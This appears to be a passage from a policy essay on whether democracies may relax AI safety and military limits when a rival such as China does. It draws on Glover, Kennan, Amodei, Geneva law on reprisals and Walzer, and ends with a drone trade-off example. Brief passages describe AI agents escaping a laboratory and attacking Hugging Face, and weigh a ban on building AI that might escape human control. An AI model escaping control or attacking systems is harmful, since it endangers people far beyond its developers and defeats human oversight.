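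Glover's reasoning also applies to a company that relaxes its standards only slightly. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, if 20 laboratories each add half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, none of them can dismiss its share as too small to count.

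But Glover's views only partly support the case for restraint. He rejects the test "what if everyone did that?", because a state that disarmed alone in a balance of terror might be annihilated. He also rejects absolute prohibitions, since he sees no principled way to decide which acts to prohibit. People who refuse to take part in a wrong that will happen anyway may be protecting their own consciences while others bear the harm. Glover accepts the excuse that the wrong will happen anyway if the side effects of taking part don't outweigh the benefits. In Polborn's model, where a second reckless developer adds no danger, he would have to let a country match its rival unless doing so caused some other harm.

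Someone who doesn't judge actions only by their consequences can go further and argue that China's carelessness doesn't give anyone permission to endanger the people a careless American system might harm, since most of them had no part in what China did. But the danger China creates could be a reason to accept some risk. Similarly, an ambulance driver may run a red light because a patient is dying, but not because another driver has just run one.

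### Becoming like the opponent

In February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a long telegram about the Soviet Union. In its last lines, reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he warned that the greatest danger was that Americans would let themselves become "like those with whom we are coping". He thought avoiding this was good strategy as well as good principle, and called every bold measure to solve America's internal problems a diplomatic victory over Moscow. Milestone Documents' *George Kennan* gives the trials and purges of the Red Scare, the American hunt for communists, as an example of the imitation he warned against.

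A government can't learn from Kennan's warning which measures to avoid. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, Dean Acheson, under secretary of state when the telegram arrived, later criticised it and summed up its recommendations as being of good heart, looking to the country's own health and presenting a good face to the world. The United States had spies, conscripts and nuclear missiles, as the Soviet Union did, and it remained a democracy.

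Eighty years later, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, offered a more specific test. Democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applied it in January 2026 to four tools that he feared autocrats would use:

- Mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda aimed at them are completely off limits.
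- Fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have legitimate uses in defending a democracy, so he would allow them with great caution and strong oversight.

Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". A handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. That would help an elected leader who didn't want to leave office as much as it would help a dictator. He doubts existing law is enough to prevent abuses. The American government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could transcribe them all and work out who was disloyal.

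The ban on domestic surveillance is one limit that doesn't depend on what the rival does. If China watches its own citizens more closely, the United States gains no military reason to watch Americans, so keeping the ban gives up very little in the competition. Anthropic kept to this limit in its dispute with the Pentagon a few weeks later.

However, Amodei's test is about how governments use AI. It hardly applies to accidents, since a laboratory that skips safety checks doesn't make its country more authoritarian. Tools that pass Amodei's test can also end up being used at home. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that Palantir, one of the companies through which the military used Claude, also worked for the American immigration-enforcement agency. Anthropic's products could therefore strengthen autocracy in America without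 crossing either of Amodei's red lines.

### Harm to the owner

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The airmen would have been no safer if Iraq had owned an equally unreliable system. The same is true of frontier AI. A similar escape from a Chinese laboratory would not have reduced the damage when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

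This prudential reason covers the accidents that Amodei's test leaves out, but it makes a limit only partly independent of the rival. The rival can change how much failure is worth tolerating, even though it doesn't change how often a system fails. An air force might ground a fighter with a bad engine in peacetime but fly it when enemy bombers are on the way. Prudence supports keeping a limit whatever the rival does only if the system is so unreliable that using it would leave its owner worse off even under such a threat.

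### How the law of war treats an enemy's violations

Most treaties are bargains. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a country may suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other party seriously violates it. In a treaty with many members, any of them may suspend its obligations if one member's breach "radically changes the position of every party". Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, because obeying a ban on a weapon becomes much more dangerous once a neighbour has broken it.

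The fifth paragraph of Article 60 makes an exception for rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people. If one army starves its prisoners, the other still has to feed the prisoners it holds. Those prisoners haven't broken any rule, and their government can't forfeit the protection on their behalf.

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians, all begin with a promise to respect the conventions "in all circumstances". According to the Lieber Institute's *Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* (2024), this means the duties bind aggressors and defenders alike, and most apply whether or not the enemy complies. One of its authors has questioned whether reciprocity has disappeared completely from the law of war, but the article reports broad agreement about most of the duties.

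Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, also requires its members to review new weapons. Under Article 36, they must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. This requirement applies even if an enemy has the same weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflict in 2019* (2019) discusses the duty to ensure that new weapons can be used lawfully, along with the loss of human control over autonomous weapons. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

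These reviews have limits. Each country carries out its own, usually in secret, and a weapon found lawful can still be a bad idea. The duty to review applies only to weapons, not to a company training a frontier model.

#### Poison gas

The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, was a limit that did depend on the enemy. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes it as a contract. Its members were bound only "as between themselves", and many declared that they would no longer be bound towards an enemy who broke it, or whose allies did. Members could also still make and store the weapons. In practice, the protocol was a promise not to use them first, according to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, which lists China and the United States among the countries that still have reservations to it.

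A limit that rests on fear of retaliation gives little protection to people who can't retaliate. Germany and its Western enemies had large stocks of gas in the Second World War and didn't use it against each other on the battlefield, probably in part because they feared retaliation. But Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, and neither victim could respond in kind.

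Members of the later treaties banning biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) promised never to have these weapons "under any circumstances". Another country's violation therefore doesn't release them, though they can withdraw with notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union.

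#### The dispute over reprisals

A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Treaties banned reprisals against prisoners of war in 1929 and against more groups in 1949, and Additional Protocol I banned them against civilians in general. Britain joined that protocol in 1998 with a reservation, which it published in *The Geneva Conventions Act (First Protocol) Order 1998* (1998). It claimed the right to take measures that the protocol would otherwise forbid, but only under these conditions:

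- The enemy has made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or other protected targets.
- The enemy has ignored a formal warning.
- The highest level of government makes the decision.
- The response is proportionate, and its sole purpose is to make the enemy stop.
- The response ends when the violations do.

An article in the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy links Britain's reservation to its experience of German bombing in the Second World War. Lindsay Moir, a law professor, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals Against Enemy Civilians, the Object and Purpose of Additional Protocol I* (2024) that the reservation is invalid because killing civilians contradicts the purpose of a treaty meant to protect them. No other country has formally objected to the reservation, but Moir doesn't think this silence makes it lawful. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in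 Customary International Humanitarian Law* concludes that the ban on such reprisals probably binds even countries that never signed the protocol, though it notes resistance from Britain and the United States.

The American government argued in 1987 that giving up reprisals would remove a significant deterrent that protects civilians on all sides. Even the ICRC accepts that fear of reprisals may help make armies obey the law. Moir answers that one reprisal leads to another and that the victims are rarely responsible for the original crime.

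Even the British version permits much less than matching. A country takes a reprisal under those conditions to make the enemy return to the rule, but dropping a safety test to keep up with China puts no pressure on China to restore its own tests and has no obvious stopping point.

### When keeping a limit could mean defeat

The philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), gave the best-known argument for breaking even the most basic rules of war. Walzer thinks armies must not attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and extreme, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people.

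Walzer thinks Britain was in that position for a time after the fall of France in 1940, when bombing German cities was almost its only way of hitting back at the Nazis. But most of the bombing came after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Britain no longer faced defeat. Walzer condemns that later bombing. He also thinks that leaders who are right to break the rule are still guilty of killing innocent people.

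A Chinese victory in AI might be extreme enough for Walzer's exception. Amodei fears that it could lead to a global totalitarian dictatorship. But it is harder to call the danger imminent when China is several months behind and hasn't attacked anyone. Someone who expects self-improving AI to make a lead permanent will answer that once the danger looks imminent, it will be too late to act. That could be true, but a government could say the same about almost any distant threat, so the exception would no longer be rare if this argument were accepted.

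The exception is also meant to save a political community. Racing to build an AI that might escape control endangers that same community, so an emergency could justify racing only if doing so reduced the total danger. The break-even test is meant to assess whether it would.

A more ordinary objection is that governments have a duty to protect their citizens. Glover's scientist can refuse a job and personally bear most of the consequences. If a president refuses to build a weapon, citizens and allies may die as a result, so leaders have a strong reason not to put their own moral purity first. But the same duty requires them to protect citizens from the country's own systems, and it doesn't entitle them to treat foreigners however they like. Voters can also decide to accept some danger to keep a limit, as majorities said they would in some of the polls on AI rules.

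In the same essay as his test, Amodei says he thinks democracies ultimately have to "match and outclass" autocracies in military power. A democracy that loses a war may not be able to keep any of its limits. This argument is most convincing against limits that give up a lot of military power, such as, perhaps, a ban on autonomous weapons. Amodei says that drones have been key to defending Ukraine and expects them to matter for Taiwan. The argument is much less convincing against a ban on spying on one's own citizens. A country can also gain power from chips, factories and trained soldiers without dropping a safety test.

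### Which limits to trade

To decide how to treat a limit, a government can ask why it adopted the limit and whether that reason still holds after the rival has broken it. The answers suggest three classes:

| Class | Reason for the limit | What the rival's conduct changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never traded | Breaking it would wrong innocent people or damage the democracy itself | Nothing | No attacks on civilians, no AI surveillance of the whole population |
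| Conditional on the rival's verified conduct | It works mainly if both sides keep it | A proven breach can release the country | An agreed pace for frontier AI, a joint ban on a type of weapon |
| Open to adjustment | It buys safety at a price in time or money | How high the price is | The length of a safety test, a waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research |

A country should have few limits that it refuses to trade away. Glover warned that too many absolute prohibitions could leave people with no way out of a disaster. The country also can't use such limits to bargain, since the rival knows it will keep them anyway. But a rival can't get the country to abandon them by cheating, or by boasting as Khrushchev did about his missiles.

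Verification is very important for conditional limits. American analysts suspected the Soviet Union of building hundreds of missiles when it had four. Britain's conditions for reprisals would be a useful model for AI limits, where much less is at stake morally. Under them, a government that thought China had broken an agreed pause would have to have evidence, warn Beijing, leave the decision to the head of government and return to the pause when China did. The conditions OpenAI announced for relaxing its safeguards include evidence and a public announcement, but not a warning to the competitor or a return to the old standard.

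The break-even test is most useful for adjustable limits. A government could reasonably shorten a waiting period from 90 days to 60 because its lead had shrunk. But officials may call any inconvenient limit adjustable, so it helps to classify limits before a crisis.

The hardest limit to classify is a ban on building AI that might escape human control. The possible victims include people in countries that have no part in the race, which is a reason never to trade the ban away. But if a rival is about to build the same system, one country's ban might protect nobody. A government could split the ban into parts. It could refuse under any circumstances to deploy a system that its own tests show it can't control, let its overall pace of development depend on China's, and adjust the length of the tests.

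### A weapon that fails its tests

Suppose a democracy's army has a drone that finds and attacks vehicles without further human intervention. The army's standard allows one wrong target in every 100 attacks. In trials, the drone attacks the army's own vehicles three times in every 100 attacks, and where there is civilian traffic, it also hits six civilian vehicles. A rival has just fielded a similar drone, and some officers want to field theirs too.

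A review under Article 36 could well find that using the drone in a town would be indiscriminate because of the danger to civilian vehicles. That finding would stand even if the rival's drones were killing civilians every day, so the army shouldn't use its own drone there.

On an empty stretch of front, the remaining danger is to the army's own side, and the limit on that danger is adjustable. Suppose the two countries are at war and the army launches 1,000 drones a month. The rival jams radio signals, so drones with human operators destroy only 200 enemy vehicles, along with two of the army's own. Autonomous drones would destroy 500 enemy vehicles and 30 of the army's own, which is 300 more enemy vehicles and 28 more friendly ones.

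If destroying ten enemy vehicles saves one friendly vehicle, the autonomous drones save 30 and lose 28, which is barely worth it. But if the enemy vehicles carry autonomous drones of their own and are twice as dangerous, the army saves 60. Without jamming, drones with human operators would destroy 450 enemy vehicles, and the autonomous ones would add only 50. The net effect on the army's own vehicles each month would be:

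| | Enemy vehicles without autonomous drones | Enemy vehicles with autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|
| The rival jams radio signals | 2 saved | 32 saved |
| The rival doesn't jam them | 23 lost | 18 lost |

In this example, the rival's new weapon makes fielding the drone more attractive but isn't enough to justify it. The army should keep its standard unless there is jamming, which would give it a reason to accept the failures for now, provided that the test results hold up in battle. If the enemy learned to trick the drones into attacking their own side ten times in 100, the army would lose 98 extra vehicles a month to save 60.

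An army that used the drone should permit it only on that stretch of front and withdraw permission when the jamming stops, much as Directive 3000.09 ties waivers to an urgent military need. In peacetime the drone would save no vehicles, so the army could fix it first and lose only whatever the drone added to deterrence. Guns, nets and jammers, not this drone, would stop the rival's drones, and the army could field those defences without lowering its standard.
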